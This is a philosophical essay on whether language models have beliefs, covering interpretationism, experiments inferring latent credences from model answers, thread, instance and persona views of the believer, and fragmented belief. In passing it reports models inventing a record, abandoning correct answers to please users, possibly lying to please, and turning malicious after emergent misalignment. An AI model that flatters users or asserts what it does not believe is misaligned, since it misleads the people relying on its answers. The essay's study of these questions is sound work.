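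Their main example is slightly altered from one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It named a man who had supposedly walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours. They then asked whether anyone can cross the Channel on foot. It answered no, because the Channel is too wide and deep, and didn't mention the conflict with its first answer. A sceptic will say that ChatGPT meant nothing by either answer.

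Cappelen and Dever reply that all of this, and more, is true of humans. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody infers that they have no beliefs. A standard for having beliefs is too high if eight-year-olds fail it. Many well-known human failings also presuppose beliefs. Someone with confirmation bias, for instance, is protecting a belief she already has.

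The sceptic can say that the strangeness of the errors is what matters. Someone who thinks St. Louis is the capital of Missouri (it is Jefferson City) has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who answers "grilled cheese sandwiches" seems not to have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever partly accept this, but argue that a strange answer counts for less once we can explain it. They gave ChatGPT the old puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but with a boat big enough for everything, and it still produced the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat at once. Its first answer was like the mistake of a student who reads too fast. The Channel question presupposes that somebody has walked across, and a system strongly compelled to do as it is asked might invent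 a record rather than reject the question.

I think this is better than just calling the first Channel answer noise, because it predicts that the bad answers will turn up on questions with false presuppositions.

An interpreter who knows this can give more weight to the second answer and attribute to the model the belief that nobody can walk to France. But the explanation assumes a desire to comply, so it helps only if that desire predicts other things the model does.

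Cappelen and Dever also suggest that what is normal for people may not be normal for language models. In the hollow mask illusion, people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards, because human vision works on the assumption that most objects bulge. We don't conclude from this that they can't see. Perhaps training gives a model its own normal conditions, and some of its oddest failures happen outside them. That may be right, but an interpreter has to specify those conditions without looking at where the model fails, because otherwise any failure could be counted as abnormal.

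Cappelen and Dever's most useful example for the noise view is a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, his gang can credit him with that narrower ability and choose its banks accordingly. If his failures follow no pattern, the gang can only be sure that he can go through the motions of safecracking, which doesn't help them plan a robbery. It may then be better to say that he can open safes and sometimes fails. Cappelen and Dever think there is no general rule for making this choice, and that we have to compare the whole theories. For beliefs, part of the comparison is measuring how much of a model's behaviour an observer can predict by attributing one belief and treating the rest as noise.

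### A hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a machine learning researcher, measured this in three settings.

| Setting | What the model reads | What it does not know | A decision it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US national health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find the werewolves among them | The game so far, as one villager sees it | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
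| Social science | The materials of a survey experiment with two conditions | Whether the average outcome is higher in condition A | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

They used 500 cases in each setting and asked nine models 16 questions about every case. Three questions ask how likely the unknown thing is, with the answer given as a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. Each question restates the case and asks the model to reason before answering. Anything the 16 answers have in common is therefore a feature of the model that persists across separate conversations, as the one-believer view requires.

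Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind the sixteen answers to a case there is a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret it as the model's credence that, say, this patient has kidney disease. If a = 1 stands for a decision to screen, then

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for all patients. The model is as likely to screen as not when logit(z) equals −α/β, so α and β together set a threshold. β also determines how sharply the decisions change around that threshold, and a low β means a lot of noise. Suppose the threshold is a credence of one third. With β at 2, the model screens a patient at z = 0.2 about 20% of the time and a patient at z = 0.5 about 80% of the time.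 With β at 4, the figures are 6% and 94%.

When a question asks for a probability as a number, a different equation applies, in which the reported number scatters around z itself, so z is on the probability scale.

The requirement that β be positive makes the relation monotone, so a higher z always makes screening more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, the exercise would prove nothing, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers. A credence of 0.61 might go with screening, 0.62 with not screening and 0.63 with screening again, and z would then be a code for the answers rather than a belief. Monotonicity is what anyone would expect of an agent that prefers to screen people who are ill. It is also a charitable assumption, because it rules out a model whose high credence in a disease makes it less likely to screen. The assumption can still fail, because z would predict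 such a model's answers badly.

### One decision in three forms

Twelve of the thirteen decisions come in triplets that present the same choice in three ways. In one version of a screening decision, the model should screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. In another, it can accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. In the third, it should decide assuming that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

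If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above one third. Screening has an expected loss of 1 − p and not screening has an expected loss of 2p, so screening is also the better choice when p is above one third.

| Form of the question | If p is 25% | If p is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 33.3% | Below it: do not screen | Above it: screen |
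| Bet at 2 to 1 | Expected loss of 0.25 points: decline | Expected gain of 0.2 points: accept |
| A miss costs twice a false alarm | Screening costs 0.75, not screening 0.5: do not screen | Screening costs 0.6, not screening 0.8: screen |

The other triplets work the same way at 20%, 10% and 5%. The match holds only for an agent that cares about nothing but expected points. A risk-averse agent might turn down the bet at 40% and still screen the patient.

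Inconsistent answers also mean little when a credence lies close to the threshold. In one Werewolf case, the model sees the game as Alex, who is not a werewolf. Two of the six other surviving players are werewolves and almost nobody has spoken yet, so the chance that any one of the six, such as Jamie, is a werewolf is about one in three. A model that votes Jamie out under one form of the 33.3% question but not another has hardly contradicted itself.

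### What Smolin and Wilder found

For each model and setting, Smolin and Wilder estimated the αs and βs from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. They also used R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, and those models reached about 60 to 90%. Weaker models did much worse on both measures. Their decisions still tended to follow z, but loosely, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes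 at a fixed credence.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated one α and β for all the forms of a decision instead of a separate pair for each question. They used only two of the forms or two of the settings for the estimate, then predicted answers in the remaining one. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but became much worse for weaker models. This is probably the study's best evidence for a belief, because an observer who knew only how a model handles patients and survey experiments could predict how it would vote in a game of Werewolf.

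For the best models, a single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together. It recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, which Smolin and Wilder measure as concordance above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For example, if all the answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 divided by 0.40, or about 92%.

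In the triplets, weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to take the same decision described another way. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds also came closest to the ones in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, though not ones that work exactly like probabilities.

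They also tested whether one hidden number was enough. If a model's answers about a patient depended on two separate things, such as how ill the patient seemed and how cautious the question made the model, then adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions. It made no detectable difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and setting. More flexible curves did not help either.

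### What the test leaves open

All of this concerns one yes-or-no matter at a time, but the coherence constraint also covers how beliefs about different matters fit together. A model could have a perfectly steady credence about each patient and still hold beliefs about medicine that contradict one another. Other tests check for that kind of incoherence.

A model can also raise its concordance by getting easy comparisons right. Almost any sensible system will correctly rank a 70-year-old diabetic patient against a healthy 25-year-old, however much its answers about each one vary. Smolin and Wilder note that people contradict themselves too, but they did not ask people their sixteen questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

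Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which they could not extract a usable answer to all sixteen questions. Among the weaker models, this left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 4B. If unusable answers tend to occur in the same cases as incoherent ones, these models' scores overstate their coherence. The exclusions don't affect the headline result, because they dropped none of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases in any of the three settings.

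A deeper worry is that predictive success may not be enough for belief. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Consider an online calculator that takes a patient's details and returns a risk of kidney disease and a recommendation for any threshold, bet or cost the user enters. One hidden number would predict its outputs perfectly. The calculator would be more predictable than every language model in the study, yet hardly anyone would say it believes the patient is ill.

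*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure from supplemented interpretationism. Pure interpretationism holds that a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, and some versions seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs. Supplemented interpretationism adds further conditions. As *AI Wellbeing* describes it, Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs to the system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

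The calculator fails Dennett's condition because its formula explains everything it does. A language model has a better claim to meeting the condition, because it has no comparable formula that anyone can read, and the same method predicts its answers about kidneys, werewolves and survey experiments. A low score on Smolin and Wilder's test is a good reason to doubt that a model has a settled credence. But the calculator example shows that a high score removes only one objection to saying that a model has one, so that claim still needs other support.

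### A stable goal behind unstable answers

On the noise view, a stray answer is a failure to express what the model believes, but the answer might instead be deliberate. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply they sketch is that varied answers may come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. In that case, a model's contradictions would be evidence that it is lying rather than that it lacks beliefs.

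A shop assistant might tell one customer that green suits everybody and the next that hardly anyone can wear it. Her wish to sell coats explains the contradiction, and her beliefs about green may still be entirely consistent. If language models are like her, their contradictory answers are compatible with the coherence constraint.

The drawback is that the model's sentences no longer show what it believes. Under Lewis's Manifestation constraint, the interpreter then has to say what reason the model had to hide its belief. When a model gives the right date and drops it because the user says "That's wrong", pleasing the user is an obvious candidate. When a user asks a neutral question about a bridge, it is much less obvious why a no would please them more than a yes. A defender could say that the wording hinted at a preference for no, but if the only evidence of the hint is the model's answer,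 the goal of pleasing the user explains that answer no better than a desire to reach the ground explains why an apple falls.

The hypothesis becomes testable if the interpreter decides beforehand which answer a user would prefer. It then predicts that the model's answers will follow that preference, and that they will become stable when she removes every sign of it. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models are under different prompts, for instance in games where a coherent plan should stay the same when the wording changes. They also note that the behaviour of a model that carries out long tasks depends on its pretraining, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, which may not combine into one stable goal.

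In Smolin and Wilder's tasks, the best models made decisions that generally fitted the probabilities they stated. This doesn't settle the question, because nobody in those tasks had a visible stake in the answer, so a model that tends to please people would have had no reason to lie.

### A credence about the bridge

Suppose the interpreter applies Smolin and Wilder's equation to the twelve answers about whether the bridge opened before 1900, nine of which were yes. If every wording has its threshold at one half and β is 1, the chance of a yes equals z, and her best estimate of the model's credence is 0.75. If β is 3 instead, her best estimate is only 0.59. She can't tell which estimate is right from this bridge alone. She would have to ask the same questions about several hundred other bridges, and ask for some probabilities too, to learn how noisy each wording is.

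This also goes some way towards answering Keeling and Street's objection that users control the temperature. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of yeses from 75% to 90%. For a one-word answer, that change doubles both α and β. The threshold stays where it was, and so does z. The objection is a good one against reading a credence directly from the share of yeses, but it has less force against a credence that the interpreter infers in this way. (The calculation is not exact for a model that writes notes first, since the temperature affects the notes as well.)

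She can also use the other bridges to interpret the three noes. If those three wordings produce a no for nearly every bridge, they have high thresholds, so she can mostly ignore them and her estimate of z goes up. If they produce a no only for certain bridges, and agree with one another where the other nine wordings disagree, a single number will fit badly. Smolin and Wilder found nothing like this, but they gave the model evidence to judge. The model has to answer the bridge question from memory, and what it recalls can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Cappelen and Dever cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions that gave the mother's name and asked who her child was.

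The interpreter still has to account for the paragraph that dates the opening to 1904. She could count it as another no and weight it by how well the model's histories of other bridges match its yes-or-no answers about them. If they match closely, this one paragraph might pull her estimate below one half, and she would have to conclude that the model leans towards a later date after all. Smolin and Wilder tested only short answers and leave longer tasks to future work, so she can't get that weight from their results.

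## Many believers, one for each conversation or persona

The paragraph about 1904 is a problem for the interpreter only because she attributes it to the same believer as the nine yes answers. Two people who give different dates for a bridge disagree, but neither has to be irrational. If each conversation with a model involves a different believer, contradictions between conversations are ordinary disagreements, and she can interpret each believer charitably on its own.

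Goldstein and Levinstein sketch this reply as an alternative to their suggestion that varied answers come from a wish to please. On this reply, each prompting session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. If someone asks a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The model does both difficult tasks well, so beliefs and desires may still best explain what happens in each session, even if no single set covers both. In a comment on pauldfr, Goldstein traced much of the talk about personas and role play to a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

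An interpreter who started from nothing in every conversation could predict very little. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?* how Goldstein and Lederman avoid this problem. They attribute the same basic desires to the subject of every conversation, namely to be helpful, honest and harmless, and add whatever goals the prompt sets, so the many subjects are much alike.

### Threads

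The philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to when she talks to a chatbot. He introduces the term "quasi-belief" to separate this question from the dispute over whether chatbots really believe anything. As Congdon (2025) quotes him in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so he can use it without accepting their theory. He calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the flat.

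In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the quasi-beliefs belong to neither the model nor the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of quasi-beliefs fits it. As for the hardware, successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, while each chip works on many people's conversations at once. A user who was talking to a chip would therefore keep switching to a different one without noticing, and each chip would be as inconsistent as the model.

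The remaining candidate is the instance, which can stay the same wherever the computing happens. The forum essay *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart when several servers maintain it. But a chatbot service may also switch models partway through a conversation, for instance to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers wants the user's conversational partner to survive the switch, so he settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation history of the one before. He describes this link between instances as roughly a relation of memory.

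Beckmann and Butlin would identify the believer with the instance. They argue from an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Its internal activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, which came out as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Something like an intention would have vanished for no reason, which to Beckmann and Butlin looks more like one subject replacing another than one subject changing its mind.

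The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any interlocutor persists through the whole conversation. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Even with detailed notes from the last appointment, the new doctor is a different person. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the comparison would be fair only if the doctors had identical brains and past experiences, in which case it is much less obvious that nobody persists. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch that the characters in such conversations may plausibly have minds that continue from one reply to the next.

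Beckmann and Butlin add that the network passes forward far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). This number is less impressive than it sounds because, as they also point out, a new server running the same model can rebuild nearly all of this information from the transcript. An interpretationist needs only that later replies depend on earlier ones as a believer's would, and she can see that in behaviour without counting links.

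### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin think philosophers have paid too little attention to personas, such as the helpful assistant. They count a character as a persona only if its beliefs and values are stable and broadly coherent.

Their evidence comes partly from a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. A few dimensions accounted for most of the differences between roles. In Gemma 2 27B, four covered 70% of the variation. The dimension that explained the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian, close to the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. When Lu and colleagues steered a long conversation towards the model's own experience, the model drifted along this dimension and began to describe itself as conscious. Chalmers calls characters of this kind "Aura" because so many people have written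 to him about one they believe they have awakened.

Beckmann and Butlin then tried to undo such a drift in Qwen 3 32B. Without changing the transcript, they edited the stored internal record of the model's earlier replies, moving it slightly back towards the assistant persona. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona has a cause inside the network that researchers can find and change.

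Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting subjects by persona. On the instance-persona view, a subject is a stretch of one conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant persona to Aura contains two subjects in succession. On the model-persona view, a subject is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a persona's behaviour wherever it appears. On this view, a user who loses her account and gets the same model to produce Aura again has found the same Aura. They don't choose between these views and the plain instance view.

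| View | What counts as one subject | Contradictions it removes | Contradictions it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | Between conversations | All those inside a conversation |
| Instance | One model's part in one conversation | Between conversations, and between models that take turns in one | Those within one model's part |
| Instance-persona | A stretch of one conversation with one persona | As for the instance, and between personas in one conversation | Those within a stretch |
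| Model-persona | One persona, in every conversation where the model adopts it | Between personas | Those within a persona, including between conversations |

The model-persona view removes much less inconsistency than the others, since nearly all everyday conversations are with the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin accept that one persona could believe both p and not-p, for example if one user credibly tells Aura about a recent event and another user, in a separate conversation, credibly tells it something incompatible. They compare this to a person whose beliefs differ over time because her experiences do, except that the persona's experiences lie on parallel branches. This is a fair reply about news, but it doesn't help with the bridge, because none of the twelve questions gave the model any evidence about when the bridge opened.

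### Five trains of thought about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested how much separate instances of a model differ in what they believe, using the kidney patients, Werewolf games and survey experiments from their main study. They asked a model to reason about, say, how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without asking for a number. They sampled five such passages for each case, and after each passage they asked for a probability five separate times. With 30 cases in each setting, this gave 750 answers per setting for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

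Typically, about half the variance in the answers to a case was between passages of reasoning, and the other half was among answers that followed the same passage. Answers that follow the same passage are therefore more alike, but not dramatically so. For example, if the probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their total variance is 100 and the variance within a passage is 50. Two answers that follow the same passage will then typically differ by √(2 × 50), or 10 points, and two that follow different passages by √(2 × 100), or about 14.

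Smolin and Wilder next sampled twenty passages per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. They predicted a branch's decisions from its stated likelihoods, and its likelihoods from its decisions. Then they repeated the predictions with evidence from a different branch of the same case. Evidence from the same branch generally worked better, sometimes much better, but evidence from another branch still had real predictive value.

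A purely model-level believer and a purely instance-level believer both fit the answers badly. The answers cluster by passage, which they would not do if the model had one credence about each patient and every answer were an independent noisy reading of it. One branch also helps predict another, which it would not do if each instance's credence were unrelated to those of other instances.

The experiment measures how far beliefs agree between branches, and agreement doesn't settle how many believers there are. So the results also don't establish a halfway view, in which the believer is partly the model and partly the instance. Two kidney specialists who trained together and read the same file will give similar answers, and each one's decisions will help predict the other's, yet they are two people. A single specialist may also reach different probabilities when she thinks a case through on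 Monday and again on Friday.

Counting the branches is also complicated, because Smolin and Wilder's probability question asks the model to reason again before it gives the number. If an instance is a model together with its text, the five answers after a shared passage come from instances that have already begun to diverge. Congdon accepts this consequence and suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of the single token.

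### Twenty questions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a case where it is hard to attribute a single set of beliefs to a chatbot even within one short conversation. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, and it says it has. The user asks a series of yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

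Suppose a thread has told the user that it has chosen an object, and that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and is found in most homes. A key and a coin both match this description. The thread is the same up to its final reply whether that reply is "key" or "coin", so before replying it believed neither that the object was a key nor that it was a coin. Its answers satisfied the coherence constraint throughout, but it falsely told the user that it had chosen an object.

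An interpreter can simply say that the thread had no belief about which object it was. A defender of many believers could reply that several subjects shared the conversation all along, one thinking of a key and another of a coin, and that only one of them gave the last reply. Shanahan and his co-authors do describe the model as keeping many possible characters in play and narrowing them down as the text grows, but they take this as a reason for caution about attributing beliefs at all. Crediting each possible character with a belief seems excessive when the simpler interpretation is available.

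Some thoughts exist before the model writes them down, as the rabbit did. The interpreter can roughly test for this by generating the last reply many times. If the chatbot names the key every time, she has some reason to say that it had the key in mind. She should keep the temperature well above zero, or the software will name the most likely object every time. A model could also write "key" in its working notes at the start, and if the notes stayed in its context window, its last reply could be checked against them.

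### Contradictions inside one conversation

ChatGPT named a man who had walked across the English Channel and then, in the same conversation, denied that anyone could. Positing one believer per conversation doesn't assign those answers to different believers. Positing one per persona doesn't obviously do so either, since both answers sound like the helpful assistant. The same problem arises when a model drops a correct date because the user writes "That's wrong." In these cases, a defender of many believers has to borrow from another view, perhaps by treating one of the answers as noise.

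Congdon raises a related objection to Chalmers. A single prompt telling a chatbot to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs, so they look to Congdon like predictions that depend heavily on context rather than psychological states.

Acting is the wrong example, though, because an actor who plays a flat-earther doesn't become one. Lewis's Manifestation constraint already allows speech to differ from belief when the speaker has a reason. Beckmann and Butlin cite some evidence that models are similar. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models that convincingly played historical figures largely kept their internal representations of which claims are true. Those representations changed more broadly after emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

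Deeper changes of this sort can also happen mid-conversation, and the views in the table disagree about those cases. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed for the worse after an iron rod went through his head. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but hardly anyone thinks that one man died and another took his place. Gage also kept his memories, just as a new persona keeps access to everything earlier in the conversation. On the instance-persona view, a new subject would begin already connected to somebody else's mental life, which Beckmann and Butlin consider a real disadvantage of the view.

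### What makes two answers the same subject's

The many-believers view can remove any inconsistency between sentences by assigning each sentence to a different believer. A believer would then be inconsistent only if its one sentence contradicted itself. The same method would let us interpret a politician who promises lower taxes in one town and higher taxes in the next as two honest people.

Interpretationism has some protection against positing too many subjects. A hypothesis about beliefs must have predictive power, and positing a subject that lasts for one sentence predicts nothing. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for subjects with coherent and fairly simple beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. But an interpreter could still divide the system only where she found a contradiction. Each subject's beliefs would then be consistent only because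 she had sorted the answers that way.

The interpreter needs a test for whether two answers come from the same subject. She must be able to apply it before she looks at the answers, and it must be able to assign two contradictory answers to one subject. Otherwise every subject would trivially satisfy the coherence constraint.

Chalmers's threads are easy to identify from the service's records of which instance received which history, regardless of what was said in it. The drawback is that statements within a single thread quite often contradict each other.

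Psychological continuity, the test that *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is less independent of what the subject believes. Parfit looked for overlapping chains of memories, intentions, character traits and the like. If shared beliefs count as links in the chain, a subject that reversed enough of its beliefs at once would by definition have been replaced, so the most serious contradictions would no longer count as contradictions within one subject. Restricting the links to memory avoids this but leads back to something like threads.

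Personas could pass the test if researchers identified them from internal activity recorded while the model was discussing something else. The researchers could then predict what each persona would say about the disputed question, and those predictions might prove wrong. This works only if personas have natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin argue for such boundaries on the grounds that a model tends to settle into a few regions and resist leaving them, with the assistant as the clearest example. They concede that the evidence on how roles are organised is limited to one study of three open models. If the assistant shades gradually into Aura, the interpreter can draw the line wherever it suits her, and the objection still applies.

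An interpretationist might use predictive accuracy to decide where one believer ends and another begins. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method can compare candidates by measuring how well their beliefs match. An obvious next step would be to make predictions using evidence from the same conversation, from another conversation with the same persona, and from a different persona, and see how much accuracy falls each time. If it fell sharply at one of these steps, a boundary could reasonably be drawn there. In the branching experiment the loss of accuracy varied from slight to substantial, so no boundary may stand out.

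### Thirteen subjects and a bridge

On the thread view, the interpreter has been talking to thirteen subjects. Nine believe the bridge opened before 1900, three believe it did not, and one believes it opened in 1904. The instance view gives the same count, and so does the instance-persona view if no conversation changed persona. None of the thirteen has contradicted itself, but twelve of them have given only one answer, so they have had little opportunity to.

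She can go back to a conversation that produced a no and ask whether people could have crossed the bridge in 1899. If the model says they could, the subject has contradicted itself one question later. If it says they couldn't, the answer is consistent, but the earlier no is now part of the text and would push the model toward that reply anyway. A better check is to regenerate the original answer many times. If three-quarters of the new replies are yes, the conversation had not settled on a no before the random draw, and the case resembles the key and the coin. She would then have to say that chance created a subject with a definite opinion about the bridge.

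On the model-persona view, by contrast, all thirteen answers presumably come from the assistant, even if one wording sounds like a tourist leaflet and another like an exam. There is then only one subject again, and it contradicts itself.

Separating the subjects also doesn't help satisfy the truth constraint. Four of the thirteen are wrong if the bridge opened before 1900, and nine are wrong if it opened later. Lewis's revised rule of charity assigns a subject the beliefs its evidence would lead it to hold. All thirteen share the same training and none received new evidence, so under this rule the interpreter has little reason to expect them to disagree.

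## One believer with divided beliefs

Suppose that, in the model's training data, tourist websites gave 1898 as the bridge's opening date and engineering papers gave 1904. An interpreter could then say that there is one believer, which picked up both dates and uses one or the other depending on the style of the question. She would not have to dismiss four of the answers as noise or count thirteen subjects. But she would have to explain how one believer can hold both dates and still be coherent enough to have beliefs.

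### Nassau Street

Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), describes a contradiction in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. If the first two were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart.

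In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every sentence. If Lewis had believed everything that followed from his three beliefs together, he would have believed that Princeton was in Peru. He didn't, and he never believed the conjunction of the three either. He thought this was because his beliefs came in overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another his belief about the railway, and both contained his belief that the two were parallel. Since no fragment contained all three, he never reasoned from all three at once. When the fragments came together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

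Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines Lewis pointing north at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he is on the train. Egan compares him to someone with two maps in an atlas, who looks at one in the street and the other on the train. He rejects the simpler account, a single map with a contradiction on it, because in each place Lewis acts like someone whose map is consistent, not like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. It's hard even to say how someone who believed that would walk to the station.

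Fragmentation preserves charity because the coherence constraint applies within each fragment, and the contradiction lies between fragments that do not guide behaviour together. The interpreter can explain what Lewis does in either place by what he wants and what he believes there, but she could not do so if she combined all his beliefs about Princeton.

Robert Stalnaker took a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He thought that a person's rational dispositions at one time could come from several belief states, and he counted her as believing a proposition if any one of those states entails it. Elga and Rayo (2019) quote the passage containing the second claim in *Fragmentation and information access*.

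Fragmentation may even be sensible. Egan argues that someone stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs is better off keeping those beliefs separate from the rest. Similarly, a model that learned from reliable and unreliable websites might do better using the leaflet date only for leaflet-style questions than using it everywhere, though that benefit would be a lucky accident.

### Davidson's partitioned mind

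Davidson also divided the mind, but to solve a different problem. His essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), describes a young man who wishes he had well-turned calves and so comes to believe that he has them. The wish causes the belief but gives him no reason to think it true. This kind of causation is ordinary between two people. If a gardener grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden, the gardener's wish causes the neighbour to want a closer look, but it is not her reason for wanting one. Davidson proposed that one mind can contain parts related in the same way. Each part must be more consistent than the whole, and the boundary between parts lies where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Parts can share beliefs, so Davidson, like Lewis, pictured them as overlapping.

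He admitted that this conflicts with charity, since dividing a mind is meant to allow inconsistency, but he thought it was a matter of degree. If an interpreter wants to attribute two dates for the bridge to one model, both fragments should agree on what a bridge is and which river this one crosses, and that 1898 came before 1904.

Lewis's version suits the bridge example better than Davidson's does. At Davidson's boundaries, one mental state, such as a wish, causes another without being a reason for it. Exam-style wording that makes a model answer "1904" also causes the answer without giving a reason for it, but the wording is not a mental state. Davidson's version would suit a model that came to believe whatever its user wanted to hear.

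### Access tables

An interpreter can't tell from a list of someone's fragments which one will guide that person in a given situation. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. "He believes that the criminal had a beard and also that he didn't" describes both witnesses equally well, although they would act differently in every line-up.

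Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a situation in which the subject has to choose or answer, with the information available to the subject in that situation. Suppose the interpreter repeats her questions about the bridge many times and finds that the nine wordings that got a yes read like tourist leaflets, while the three that got a no read like engineering exams. Her table might look like this:

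| Elicitation condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| A question worded like a tourist leaflet | The bridge opened in 1898 |
| A question worded like an engineering exam | The bridge opened in 1904 |
| A request for a history of the bridge | The bridge opened in 1904 |
| Any question about the bridge | The bridge crosses a river; 1898 came before 1904 |

The table has two fragments, one for leaflet questions and one for everything else, and they overlap in the last row. The table accounts for all thirteen answers.

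To get predictions from a table, the interpreter assumes that the subject will do whatever best satisfies its desires, given the information in the row for its present situation. Elga and Rayo prefer to put credences in the rows, and their paper *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a decision theory with a separate set of credences for each kind of choice. Suppose the model's credence that the bridge opened before 1900 is 0.9 for leaflet questions and 0.2 for exam questions. It can take a bet that wins one point if the bridge opened before 1900 and loses two if it didn't. The expected gain at credence p is p − 2(1 − p), which is 0.7 points in the leaflet row and −1.4 in the exam row. A model that wants points should accept the bet in a leaflet-style question and refuse it in an exam-style one.

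By Stalnaker's rule, the model believes that the bridge opened before 1900, because one fragment entails this, and it also believes that the bridge opened in 1904. Elga and Rayo find that rule tempting but reject it. They would attribute a belief to a divided subject only if its table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with the belief, and they do not think any simple principle settles how much is enough. Here it may be best to describe the table without deciding whether the model believes that the bridge opened before 1900.

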